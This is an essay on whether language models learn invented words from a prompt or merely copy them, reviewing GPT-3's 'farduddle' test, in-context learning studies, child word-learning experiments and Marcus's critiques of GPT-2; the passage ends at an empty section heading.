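# Do language models learn invented words from a prompt, or repeat them?

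## Background: how a language model meets an invented word

A language model is a computer program that continues the text a user gives it, called the prompt. A prompt can include an invented word and explain its meaning. Researchers make up such words, which linguists call "nonce words", for tests so that the model's training data cannot have contained them with that meaning. Models can often use such a word in a sensible sentence immediately, but researchers disagree about whether the model has then learned the word or has only rearranged what the prompt already contained.

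The disagreement goes back at least to May 2020, when OpenAI described its model GPT-3. In one prompt, OpenAI told GPT-3 that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and GPT-3 produced a sentence about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles". The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) found this more remarkable than most of the other results. A commenter under the post argued that memorised text could not explain successes of this kind, while a general ability to reason could. nostalgebraist was not persuaded, and thought some subtle form of text recognition was more likely to explain GPT-3's results on arithmetic and letter puzzles. The blogger proposed testing this by giving the model fake arithmetics, in which the plus sign means something else, and seeing whether it does roughly as well as with real arithmetic.

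A model can't use an invented word from memory, but a definition in the prompt gives it another easy route. If it can already write about excited children jumping, it only needs to replace the familiar phrase "jump up and down" with the new word. However, the little sister, the game of tag and the plural "farduddles" were not in the definition. How much these additions count as evidence that the model learned the word depends partly on how a model produces a sentence from a prompt.

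### Weights, attention and tokens

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's illustration, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "so long and thanks for". The program picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Chatbots produce every answer this way, and a language model produced the sentence about farduddles the same way.

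The probabilities come from a neural network, a very long calculation whose settings are numbers called weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next word in passages of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more probable. After training, the weights are fixed, and a user's prompt does not change them. A definition in the prompt can therefore affect the output only through the temporary numbers that the network computes from that prompt.

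Attention lets a definition at the top of a prompt affect a sentence much further down. Language models of this kind, called transformers, contain many attention heads. GPT-3, for example, has 96 in each of its 96 layers. At each position in the text, a head scores the earlier positions and draws information from the high-scoring ones into the calculation at the current position. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a head links the "her" in "damage to her home" to the woman mentioned earlier in the sentence. Some heads, known as induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current piece of text and predict whatever followed it there, which lets a model copy text from the prompt. Other heads might carry over something of what the definition means, so knowing that a model uses attention isn't enough to tell whether it copied the definition's wording or used its meaning.

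Models read and write tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words, so "word" has been a simplification so far. Byte-pair encoding, a common method for building tokens, starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the two neighbours that occur together most often. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this in its chapter on words and tokens with the text "set new new renew reset renew". Two pairs tie for most frequent, n before e and e before w, with four occurrences each. The method joins n and e first, into "ne", then joins "ne" and w into "new", and a few merges later it forms the prefix "re". Real systems carry out tens of thousands of merges on a huge body of text and end up with vocabularies of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Most English words get a token of their own. A rare or unknown word is split into several tokens, in the worst case single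 letters or bytes, so any word can be represented.

*Pseudowords as probes* (2026), a study of how models treat made-up Italian words, gives two examples from GPT-4o. The model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, divides "silargloipe" into four tokens (sil, arg, lo, ipe) and "mesetta" into two (mes, etta). To write "silargloipe", the model produces its four tokens in order, all of which are already in its vocabulary. If the word is in the prompt, attention makes each next token easy to predict. So when a model correctly spells a word that is new to it, that is no evidence that it has attached a meaning to the word.

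The pieces can also suggest what an invented word means. The ending "-etta" is an Italian diminutive, so a model might guess that a mesetta is something small before anyone defines it. "Silargloipe" contains far fewer clues. A tester who uses words like "mesetta" therefore has to measure how well the model does without a definition.

### In-context learning, definitions and examples

In-context learning is the usual name for the effect of a prompt on a model's performance. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, used the term for cases in which a model is given an instruction or some worked examples in its prompt and carries out the task by predicting what comes next. More loosely, the term covers any improvement on a task that comes from text in the prompt while the weights stay fixed. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues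 left open whether this "learning" involves learning a new task from scratch or recognising a pattern from training, and they meant their terms to cover both.

They also set the terms for how many worked examples a prompt contains. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no worked examples, a one-shot prompt contains one, and a few-shot prompt contains several. Few-shot prompts for GPT-3 typically contained between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens that the model could take in at once.

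Counting shots gets confusing with invented words, because an example of the task may not use the word being tested. Suppose a prompt defines one invented word and uses it in a sentence, then defines a second and asks for a sentence with that one. The prompt is one-shot because it shows the task done once, but it contains no example of the second word in use.

A definition explains an invented word in familiar words. This allows substitution, in which the model treats the invented word as a stand-in for something it already knows. An example of use shows the word in a sentence and leaves the model to infer its meaning. *KoAGE* (2026), a study of real Korean coinages rather than words invented for a test, suggests that the value of an example depends on how much the word's form already reveals. Adding a sentence that used the word raised scores by 13 points for institutional terms, most of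 which are strings of nouns whose parts supply the meaning, and by 20 to 21 points for the other two groups of words.

Many tests give the model both a definition and an example of use. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) reports an experiment with ten invented expressions, among them "to wink at Pringles". The prompt gave GPT-4o a definition and a usage, then asked it to interpret the expression in a different grammatical setting, as in "I'm so stressed, I need to wink at a lot more than Pringles." GPT-4o inferred the right meaning for all ten. Because the expressions were invented, memory of them can't explain this result. But the prompt always included the definition, so the result can't show how much GPT-4o would have worked out from the usage alone.

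### Why psychologists invent words for children

A child who says "witches" may know how English forms plurals, or she may have memorised the word. To tell which, the psychologist Jean Berko asked children for the plurals of words they could not have heard, such as "gutch", in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958). Testers of language models invent words for a similar reason. *DERELAB* (2026), a set of reasoning problems in which later information can overturn earlier conclusions, uses them to stop models answering from remembered facts about real things. Familiar words also cause another difficulty. *KoAGE* found that a model's existing analysis of how a familiar word was formed could persist even when the prompt gave the correct definition.

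In Berko's best-known item, the experimenter shows a child a picture of a birdlike creature and says that this is a wug. The experimenter then says that now there is another one and begins a sentence for the child to finish: "There are two ..." The full test had 27 picture cards and covered plurals, past tenses, possessives and comparatives. Nineteen preschoolers aged four to five and 61 first-graders aged five and a half to seven took the whole test. Twelve adults, all college graduates, supplied the answers that counted as correct.

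Ninety-one percent of the children said "wugs". They did worse with invented words that already end in a hissing or buzzing sound. Although 91% could give "glasses" as the plural of "glass", only 36% said "tasses" for two of a creature called a tass, and only 28% said "nizzes". Most of the others confidently repeated the singular, as in "two tass". So the children knew the form "glasses" without knowing the rule that produces it. Berko concluded that they did follow rules, but simpler ones than adults use: they added an s or z sound, and left the word alone if it already ended in a similar sound.

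"Wugs" is good evidence of a rule for plurals. It is hardly evidence that a child has learned what a wug is, since the answer would be the same if the word named a kettle. The plural in GPT-3's "crazy farduddles" has the same limit. Grammar and meaning can come apart in the other direction too. According to *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), models picked up the meaning of invented words from the preceding text, yet did not extend to invented adjectives a restriction that they observed with familiar ones. (English speakers say that a child is asleep but avoid "the asleep child".)

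### One new colour word

Studying how people learn what a word means requires a different experiment. In *Acquiring a Single New Word*, Carey and Bartlett (1978) introduced three-year-olds to "chromium" as a name for olive green. The word is real, but the children did not know it. A nursery-school teacher would take a child aside, for example while setting up for snacks, and ask for the chromium tray, not the red one. No one told the child that this was a lesson. Because there were only two trays, the child could fetch the right one by avoiding the red one, without attending to "chromium", so fetching it did not count as learning.

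A different adult tested the children seven to ten days later. The children named some colours, including olive, and picked out "the chromium one" from nine colours. They also said whether various words were colours, including "chromium" and a nonsense word, "tearval". Ten weeks after that first round, the teacher used "chromium" twice more, two days apart, and the children took the tests again about a week later.

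Nineteen children completed the experiment. At the first test, eight of them chose olive for "chromium", but so did 30% of a control group of 20 children who had never heard the word, presumably because olive looked like the odd colour out. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant after one encounter and only marginally so after three. The evidence for learning from a single hearing comes more from the other tasks. In these, one child called olive "crum", and four of the eight children who understood the question about which words were colours accepted "chromium" while rejecting "tearval".

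By the end, eight of the 19 children had learned nothing that the tests could detect, and one had learned the word fully, naming olive "chromium" and passing the other tasks. The rest had learned part of it. Two took "chromium" to be another word for green. Others seemed to know that olive had its own name but could not recall it, and said things like "I forgot".

Carey and Bartlett called the first, partial step in learning a word "fast mapping". A child who hears a new word once or a few times may register that it is a word, perhaps that it names a colour, and perhaps which colour. Learning the rest takes much longer, and Carey and Bartlett found that children did this in quite individual ways. The term has since come to suggest that children learn words almost instantly, but the original figures hardly support this. Munro, McGregor and colleagues (2012) started from the observation that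 children rarely remember a fast-mapped word for even five minutes. To find out why, they gave 49 children (mean age 33 months) six exposures to each of eight invented names for unfamiliar toys. They asked for the names immediately, after one minute, after five minutes and again days later.

A child in these studies has to answer after hearing the teacher's sentence, sometimes a week later. A model usually answers with the definition still in its prompt, where attention can reach it at every step, so it can answer well without remembering the word as a child must. Jurafsky and Martin point out that whatever a model has picked up from its prompt is lost when the conversation ends, and the next conversation has to supply it again.

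## The GPT-3 experiment with invented words, and what prompt examples do

The farduddle sentence comes from "Learning and Using Novel Words", a short passage late in the results of the GPT-3 paper. Brown and colleagues took the task from developmental linguistics, citing Carey and Bartlett's study. The learner either gets a definition and has to use the word in a sentence, or sees the word used once and has to work out its meaning. OpenAI tested GPT-3 only on the first version, and the researchers judged its sentences by reading them, without computing a score.

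### Six words, five completions

For each invented word, a person wrote a definition, followed by "An example of a sentence that uses the word", the invented word and "is:". GPT-3 then wrote the example sentence, except for the first word, whatpu, where a person wrote it to give GPT-3 a pattern to follow. Each finished entry stayed in the prompt, so when GPT-3 reached the last word, screeg, the prompt contained five entries, and GPT-3 had written the sentences in four of them.

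| Invented word | Definition in the prompt | Example sentence | Who wrote the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| whatpu | a small, furry animal from Tanzania | "We were traveling in Africa and we saw these very cute whatpus." | a person |
| farduddle | doing one means jumping up and down really fast | During a game of tag, the narrator's little sister gets excited and "started doing these crazy farduddles" | GPT-3 |
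| yalubalu | a vegetable that looks like a big pumpkin | On a trip to Africa, the narrator "tried this yalubalu vegetable" from a garden there and found it delicious | GPT-3 |
| Burringo | a car that accelerates very fast | The family keeps a Burringo in the garage, "that my father drives to work every day" | GPT-3 |
| Gigamuru | a Japanese musical instrument | The narrator got a Gigamuru from an uncle: "I love to play it at home" | GPT-3 |
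| screeg | to screeg something is to swing a sword at it | "We screeghed at each other for several minutes", then went outside and ate ice cream | GPT-3 |

GPT-3 wrote five of the six example sentences, and a person wrote the first. In a critique, nostalgebraist counts six successes in six tries, probably because Brown and colleagues themselves referred to "the 6 examples we generated".

Brown and colleagues generated the items in one sitting and did not drop or retry any prompt. This matters because a model's output is partly random, and a tester who tries often enough can usually get an impressive result. The researchers judged every sentence a correct or at least plausible use of its word. They found "screeghed at each other" slightly awkward, though it could describe a toy sword fight. They concluded that GPT-3 "appears to be at least proficient" at the task.

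Each sentence became part of the prompt for the next, so the five sentences came from one continuous run rather than five separate trials. Even five separate successes would leave the true success rate very uncertain. The same people also designed the test and judged the sentences. The sentences are still as surprising for 2020, but we have to learn most of what we can from them by reading them closely.

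### The farduddle sentence, phrase by phrase

When GPT-3 wrote about farduddles, its prompt contained two definitions and one example sentence. That is little enough to check each phrase against.

GPT-3's sentence opens with "One day when I was playing tag with my little sister", though nothing in the prompt mentions a game or a child. The structure resembles the whatpu sentence in the prompt, which also begins with what people were doing ("We were traveling in Africa") and then has something happen. But many English anecdotes begin this way, so GPT-3 hardly needed the prompt to produce that structure.

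Next, the sister "got really excited". The definition uses "really" to modify "fast", but it doesn't mention excitement. Excitement suits the meaning well because excited children jump up and down, so this is the best sign in the sentence that the definition affected what GPT-3 wrote. Substitution would also produce it, since sentences about excited children jumping up and down are ordinary.

The verb in "started doing" comes from the definition, which begins "To do a" and so presents a farduddle as something one does. Of the last three words, "these crazy farduddles", only "crazy" is new. The phrase closely follows the end of the human-written sentence, which also has "these", an adjective and the invented word in the plural. The conversational use of "these", which refers to nothing mentioned earlier, also carries over from the whatpu sentence.

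The prompt therefore accounts for nearly all the grammar around the invented word, but not for the scene, which GPT-3 must have built from what it had learned about children and jumping. The scene is too vague for a reader who had only the sentence to work out what a farduddle is. A farduddle might be a cartwheel or a silly dance, since nothing in the sentence requires the movement to be fast or to go up and down.

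The other completions are similarly loose. The Burringo sentence doesn't use the fast acceleration and would fit any car, and the Gigamuru sentence would fit any instrument. The yalubalu sentence mentions neither a pumpkin nor the vegetable's size. It mentions Africa, which is not in the definition and very likely comes from the whatpu sentence two entries earlier. The odd "at" in the screeg sentence may come from substituting "screeg" for "swing a sword" in the phrase "swing a sword at", since the definition uses "screeg" without a preposition.

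Still, the definitions clearly had some effect. Each sentence suits the kind of thing its definition describes. The Burringo, a car, is driven to work, and the yalubalu, a vegetable, is delicious, so swapping the two words would make both sentences nonsensical. GPT-3 could hardly have worked out from the spellings alone which word meant the car. A control without definitions would have shown how well it could do with only the spelling and the sentence pattern, but Brown and colleagues did not report one.

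### The first argument about it

nostalgebraist wrote the critique in late May 2020, immediately after the paper came out, and complained that OpenAI had treated one of its most interesting results as a sideshow. Earlier language programs had struggled with this sort of task, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of GPT-2, had concentrated on this kind of ability. Yet the paper had no larger sample of invented words, no metric and no comparison across model sizes, although it had all of these for something like 40 other tasks. The missing comparison is the hardest to understand. Brown and colleagues had trained eight versions of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and could have given the same six definitions to each. If the smallest had written equally good sentences, the ability would have looked much more like pattern-copying than like something that GPT-3's size had made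 possible.

Commenters on the post also discussed what prompt examples do in general. One pointed out that GPT-3 does much better at arithmetic when its prompt includes solved examples. The commenter argued that because the weights are the same either way, the improvement has to happen while the model processes the prompt, and that this takes a general ability to detect and continue patterns. Another wrote that GPT-3 was "literally smart enough to figure out what addition is" from 50 examples.

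The blogger nostalgebraist found the 50 examples puzzling, because a model that can add should not need 50 solved sums to recognize that the task is addition. The fiftieth sum could perhaps rule out a system that looks like addition 98% of the time, but nobody would seriously consider such a system, and it is hard to think what else the sum could convey that the first 49 had not. When a commenter brought up the invented words as evidence of general reasoning, nostalgebraist replied that they were irrelevant to that claim, which concerned formal systems with no relation to English, but conceded that the paper's word-scrambling results might be relevant.

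In those tests GPT-3 had to recover a word from a garbled version. When random punctuation marks or spaces separated the letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", it succeeded 8% of the time with an instruction alone, 45% with one example and 67% with many. For words with rotated letters ("lyinevitab" for "inevitably"), the figures were 4%, 22% and 38%. Brown and colleagues took the low scores without examples as a sign that GPT-3 learned these tasks at test time, since such garbling is probably uncommon in training text.

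"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" is more cautious about few-shot prompts in general. A footnote describes its terms for in-context learning as "intended to remain agnostic" about whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one from training. The paper later describes a spectrum of possibilities between the two and says that GPT-3's place on it might differ from task to task. It says that translation must be learned in training, but that tasks with scrambled or nonsense words seem "especially likely to be learned de novo", that is, from scratch.

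### Examples as a way to name the task

Translation became the main evidence for the other possibility, task recognition. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that the examples in GPT-3's prompts mostly serve for "task location", which means indicating which of the tasks the model can already do it should perform. A few sentence pairs aren't enough to teach French, so if GPT-3 translates better after seeing them, it must have already learned French.

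Reynolds and McDonell tested this with French-to-English translation on two of the smaller GPT-3 models, which they listed at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. Their simplest prompt had no example or instruction, only the word "French", a colon and the French phrase, then the word "English" and another colon. On the larger model, this prompt scored 33.3 on a standard scale of translation quality, while a prompt in OpenAI's style with ten worked examples scored 27.9. When they added one worked example to the colon prompt, the score fell to 27.6. The outputs showed that this happened because GPT-3 treated the example as the first part of a continuing story, and content from the example appeared in the translation.

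The comparison has several weaknesses. On the smaller model, the colon prompt did slightly worse than the ten examples (23.5 against 25.1). OpenAI's published scores with 64 examples, 36.4 and 38.3, are higher than any Reynolds and McDonell obtained. When they reproduced OpenAI's one-example prompt on the larger model, they scored 24.1 instead of the published 31.4, so their ten-example score may be too low as well. They also tested only one language pair, because of their budget. The experiment does show that a low zero-shot score can result from a badly worded prompt, in which case the improvement with examples doesn't measure learning. The same doubt applies to the scrambled words, since a model that scores 4% with only an instruction may be unable to do the task or may not have identified it.

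The blogger janus looked at what GPT-3 wrote when translation failed. The same critic as before, now signing as nost (2021), summarised the findings in *larger language models may disappoint you*. Without examples, GPT-3 often did not attempt a translation, and instead produced a blank line, repeated the French, or wrote another French phrase. An average score hides this, because a mixture of good translations and complete failures can have the same average as uniformly mediocre translations. On this evidence, nost wrote, the examples had informed "an already competent translator that you are requesting a translation".

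janus did not draw so general a conclusion. In a comment under the post, janus wrote that GPT-3 was capable of learning from its prompt, and that translation was simply a misleading place to look for it. A model that continues a long story has to take account of what the story has revealed about its characters, and it can't have picked that up in training. This is much closer to the case of an invented word than translation is, because a made-up character's personality and the meaning of "farduddle" both exist only in the prompt.

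The same comment gives an example of how unreliable prompts are as a measure of ability. janus asked GPT-3 to sort lists of five whole numbers. It got 28% right with a plain description of the task, and 50% with ten worked examples. With a prompt written like documentation for the programming language Python, and no examples, it got 76%. The third prompt contained no extra information about how to sort numbers, so GPT-3 could evidently sort much better than it did with the first two.

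### Random, flipped and arbitrary labels

If examples only identify the task, wrong examples should work nearly as well as right ones. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this on a large scale in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, using classification and multiple-choice tasks, such as deciding whether a text is positive or negative. A typical prompt contained 16 labeled texts and then a new text for the model to label. In the critical condition, the researchers replaced the 16 labels with random ones, so a glowing review might be labeled "negative".

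Replacing the correct labels in the examples with ones picked at random from the available labels made surprisingly little difference. Across 26 datasets and six models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, each tested with two ways of reading off the answer, performance fell by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Other changes did more harm. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models had to produce the label directly. Examples that didn't pair a text with a label were about as useless as no examples. The models could already tell which reviews were positive, and apparently used the examples to find out what sort of text to expect, which labels were available and how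 to lay out an answer.

Min and colleagues asked whether a model learns at test time, and answered that it depends on the definition. Their results suggested that models do not learn new tasks if learning means picking up the correspondence between inputs and labels from the prompt, but that they do learn if it includes adjusting to the prompt's format and kind of text. They predicted that in-context learning might fail on any task whose input-label correspondence the model had not already learned in training. They also suspected that instructions work in the same way, by bringing out a capacity the model already has without teaching it anything new.

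That prediction is hard to reconcile with the "farduddle" example. A definition is a kind of instruction, and training on ordinary text would not connect the word "farduddle" with jumping. Min and colleagues did note that artificial tasks might depend more on correct labels, and that they had not tested tasks in which the model writes free text. Both exceptions apply to the GPT-3 experiment, since its task is artificial and the model writes free text.

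Random labels are also a limited test, because they remove the information in the pairing without replacing it. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) instead reversed the labels in the prompt, so that positive examples were labeled "negative" and negative examples "positive", but scored the answers against the correct labels. A model that follows its prompt should then score far below the 50% expected from guessing, while a model that relies on the usual meaning of "positive" should still score well.

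The result depended on the model. When all the labels were reversed, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was mostly following the prompt. Small models hardly changed their answers. Even the largest GPT-3 dropped only to about the level of guessing, so the reversed examples disrupted how it used "positive" and "negative" without reversing it. Instruction training did not always make models more likely to follow the reversed labels. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while the instruction-trained versions never got clearly below 50%.

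In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with words unrelated to the task, usually "foo" and "bar". This is almost a test of invented words, because the model can learn only from the examples that "foo" means "negative" in a particular prompt. Large models lost very little accuracy compared with ordinary labels, while small ones lost a good deal. On two of the harder tasks, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 reached more than 80%, while smaller related models were near chance. However, the model already had the meaning it needed to attach to "foo", just as GPT-3 already had the meaning "jumping up and down".

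Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) retested random labels in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* and disagreed with Min and colleagues. They measured the probability a model gave to the correct label, as well as whether its top answer was right, for every number of examples that fit in the prompt. Random labels nearly always made the probabilities worse wherever the model could do the task at all. The effect grew with the number of examples and tended to be greater in larger models. Min and colleagues would have missed much of this because they used 16 examples and mostly smaller models, and did not measure probabilities.

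Their other experiment bears more directly on the question here. They wanted a task that no model could have seen, so they made one from private messages between two of the three authors. The prompt contained messages labelled with the sender, and the model had to say who had written a new one. Llama 2 models did significantly better than guessing, and results improved with more examples and larger models. The models might well have had a general idea of how to tell writers apart, but they could only have learned how these two people write to each other from the prompt, so it is hard to describe this as task recognition.

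Kossen and colleagues found that when the labels in a prompt contradicted a model's tendencies from training, its performance improved for a while, then levelled off before the model fully switched to the new labels. When the labelling rule changed partway through the prompt, the examples nearest the end had more influence. They therefore did not conclude that models learn as an ideal learner would.

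### Proofs, definitions and more recent tests

*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) also makes a theoretical case for recognition. It analyses a model whose training text is a mixture of many hidden tasks, and proves that such a model can pick up one of these tasks efficiently from examples in its prompt. It concludes that in-context learning is more about identifying the task than learning it. But the proof is about tasks that are already in the mixture. The meaning of a newly invented word is not in the mixture, unless "using whatever word the prompt defines" counts as a single very broad task.

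Other researchers allow for both. According to *In-Context Language Learning* (2024), a few English and Spanish sentence pairs can prompt a model to translate, even though they don't come close to specifying how. But models also seem capable of some "real learning", in which they infer a rule from a large range of possible ones. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) notes that recent work has moved from treating in-context learning as a single procedure to the view that models use different strategies under different conditions. If that is right, evidence from French translation may not apply to invented words.

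*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats two kinds of error separately in its mathematics. A model can select the wrong task, or it can select the right one and generalise badly from the examples. In this theory, training data with more extreme cases improves task selection, especially when the test differs from the training, but worsens generalisation when there is little training data. The supporting experiments used numerical tasks, so the paper offers a useful distinction for studying invented words but no direct evidence about them.

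*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) is the most direct attempt at an answer. It starts from "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard definition in computer science. A learner sees examples drawn from a distribution P, which describes how often each kind of case turns up. It has learned the task if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new cases is at most ε, where δ and ε are numbers below one half that set how much failure is acceptable. This must also hold when the new cases come from a different distribution, Q. By this definition, a student who can solve only problems that look like those in the textbook has not learned the subject. The definition does not specify how the learner must store what it has learned, so fixed weights do not disqualify a language model.

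By this definition, in-context learning can count as learning, so the study measured how well it works. It tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and two smaller models on nine artificial tasks, such as deciding whether a string of digits contains an even number of zeros or whether a route through a maze is valid. The data were strings of symbols instead of ordinary language, so the models had to rely on the prompt. The prompts varied in style and contained up to 100 examples, and the main results cover 1.89 million predictions per model.

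Accuracy rose with the number of examples and was highest at 50 to 100, many more than few-shot prompts usually contain. With that many examples, prompts in which random words replaced the task description did about as well as sensible ones. But accuracy dropped as the test cases became less like the examples, and scores on closely related tasks differed by as much as 31 percentage points. On half of the tasks, simple older methods such as decision trees beat the models' average. The paper's conclusion is that in-context learning does count as learning but is not robust.

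It is doubtful how much of this applies to a word like "farduddle". The test used models from 2023 and 2024 and left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. More importantly, its tasks required a model to infer a rule from many examples, whereas a definition states the rule in a single sentence of ordinary English. The finding that nonsense instructions work as well as real ones can't hold for definitions, because if random words had replaced the definition of "Burringo", GPT-3 would have had no way to infer that a Burringo was a car.

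### What task recognition leaves unexplained

Learning an invented word is separate from recognizing the task of using it in a sentence. The task is familiar, since dictionaries often follow a definition with an example sentence, and GPT-3 had surely seen this format many times in training. The whatpu entry only needed to show that the same format was wanted here. Task recognition explains that part of GPT-3's success well. The pattern that "these crazy farduddles" shares with "these very cute whatpus" suggests that the entry influenced GPT-3's wording as well as its format.

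Recognition can't explain why the farduddle sentence is about an excited child and the Burringo sentence is about driving to work. The sentences differ because the words mean different things, and if the words really were new, GPT-3 could get their meanings only from the prompt. In this respect, the invented words resemble the private messages in Kossen and colleagues' experiment.

A sceptic could reasonably reply that GPT-3 had already learned what jumping up and down is and, from glossaries and dictionaries, that after "X means Y" one can treat X as Y. The only new thing would then be the pairing of a string with a familiar idea, which the prompt stated outright. The model that sorted private messages at least had to infer what distinguished the two writers.

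But people often learn words by pairing a new name with something they already know. The children in Carey and Bartlett's study could see olive green before they had a name for it, and an adult who learns a synonym learns only the pairing. Brown and colleagues remarked that it isn't clear what humans learn from scratch and what they owe to earlier examples. If the pairing counts as learning for a person, its simplicity isn't enough reason to say that a model hasn't learned. A further reason might be that the person retains the pairing, or that they can use the word in situations the definition did not prepare them for.

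The GPT-3 experiment provides almost no evidence on the second of these, because GPT-3 chose its own situations. A model asked for any sentence can write the most typical one, which is where substitution works best. To meet de Wynter's condition about a different distribution, the tester would have to choose the situation, preferably an unusual one.

The label experiments suggest another improvement to the test. One could define "farduddle" as a kind of soup, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, and check whether GPT-3 now writes about the little sister eating. A stricter test would ask a question whose correct answer changes with the definition, and the later test set WinoDict takes a similar approach. One could also give a familiar word a new meaning. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-3 would have had much more trouble with this than with "farduddle", which had no earlier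 meaning to interfere. In their experiments, GPT-3 did not swap "positive" and "negative" even when every example in the prompt did.

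## How models copy invented words: GPT-2 and after

To write a sentence about farduddles, GPT-3 had to reproduce a word that did not appear in its training data. Current models do this easily, but in the 1990s the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the neural networks common at the time could not learn to do it. His argument does not apply to GPT-2 and GPT-3, for reasons that show how little information a model needs about a word to copy it.

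### Why copying a new word looked hard

*Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) starts from things that people do easily with words they have just met. Someone who learns that all gronks are bleems and that all bleems are blickets can conclude that all gronks are blickets. Someone who first hears the name Dweezil as the subject of a sentence can use it as the object of the next one. Even babies seem to do something similar. *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind* (2003), describes an experiment in which seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to sequences like "ga na ga" and "li ti li". Afterwards they attended longer to sequences like "wo fe fe", which break the pattern, than to ones like "wo fe wo", although all the test syllables were new.

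One explanation is that the mind has rules with variables, which work like the x in an equation and can take any value. Marcus was arguing against researchers who hoped to explain language without such rules, using networks of simple units whose connections change with training. In many of these networks, each word had its own input unit and output unit. Suppose a researcher trains one to complete "a rose is a rose", "a frog is a frog" and so on, and then gives it "a blicket is a". A person would immediately answer "blicket". The network has an input unit and an output unit for "blicket", but neither was active during training.

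The failure comes from how training changes the weights. A unit inside the network receives the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where each x is the activity of an input unit, each w is the weight of the connection from it, and b is a constant. After every example, training changes each weight by some multiple of its x. If the "blicket" unit was off in every example, its x was always 0, so its weights never changed and still have the random values they started with. When "blicket" appears, the rest of the network receives a random signal.

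The output side also has a problem, because each output unit has its own incoming weights. The correct value for the "blicket" unit was "off" in every example, so training only pushed it towards staying off. Part of what the network learned about producing "rose" is in the "rose" unit's weights, and that part does not carry over to "blicket". Marcus gives a smaller example, in which a network learns to reproduce 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000 and is then given 1111. People answer 1111, but some networks answer 1110, which fits the training examples just as well because all four end in 0.

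Marcus accepted that a network could copy a number the way a computer does, by doing the same thing to each bit, whatever its value. His 1998 argument covered two kinds of network that were common at the time, and he allowed that a network that implemented operations on symbols might avoid their limitation.

### How tokens and attention get round the problem

A language model builds an invented word from tokens already in its vocabulary, so it needs no separate unit for the word. The input and output units for those tokens have all had plenty of training, and only the order of the tokens is new.

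An attention head uses the same weights whichever token it passes on, so what it learns from repeating "rose" can also apply to the pieces of "blicket". This is close to the copying operation that Marcus described in computers, except that it developed during training instead of being written by an engineer.

Attention alone would probably not be enough to copy invented words. If each invented word had its own new token, the attention head could pass on only that token's untrained numbers, and Marcus's argument would apply again.

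### What GPT-2 kept from its prompts

OpenAI introduced GPT-2 in 2019, and people who tried it could see it carry names from a prompt into its own text. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020), Marcus listed this among the system's strengths, calling GPT-2 "impressively good at sticking to the characters and entities" in a passage. A passage about Chris and Terry would probably lead to more text about them. One sample he printed begins with a Dr. Marcus who "is not entirely fond of GPT-2". The next sentence repeats the name correctly but changes the subject to a Chinese invasion of Xinjiang, and the passage ends with a retreat to Taiwan.

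Chris, Terry and Marcus are ordinary names that surely appeared in GPT-2's training data, so repeating them is weaker evidence of copying than repeating invented words would be. The reports from 2019 and 2020 are mostly anecdotes of this kind. There seems to be no controlled study of GPT-2 on words defined in its prompt, so it is hard to say how much of GPT-3's success with "farduddles" was new.

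Several of Marcus's tests of GPT-2 required it to use a fact as well as repeat a name. When the prompt was "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent", GPT-2 continued with "Greek", and it gave equally sensible answers for Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. Marcus then tried five places that probably appear less often in web text. GPT-2 named a language for each, but it was much less reliable at choosing the right one. It got Figueres, in Spain, right, but answered "Creole" for Mykonos and "English" for Hamburg.

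Another of these tests comes closer to giving a definition. The prompt stated that Delphi is in Greece and Venice is in Italy, and that a man came from Delphi and a woman from Venice. It then asked which language the man most likely spoke. Marcus printed three continuations from GPT-2, which gave the language as Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic". The prompt contained the fact GPT-2 needed, just as GPT-3's prompt contained the definition of "farduddle", but two of the three continuations did not use it correctly.

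GPT-2 did no better with small stories about quantities. It answered that two trophies and one more made five, and that four plates with one cookie on each held 24 cookies. Its accuracy was about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark that Marcus presented in December 2019. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) gives another example from a benchmark he was developing. GPT-2 answered the question "Where are my clothes?" with "at my mom's house", which is a place, but the wrong one. He called GPT-2's representations "thin and unreliable".

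The pattern in these examples is fairly consistent. GPT-2 was good at keeping the names in a passage and producing the right kind of word, but much worse at working out what followed from the passage. However, a critic chose the examples, GPT-2's answers varied from one run to the next, and a handful of samples can't establish a success rate. The examples are also dated, since current models answer such questions easily.

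### Repeating tokens that the models had hardly seen

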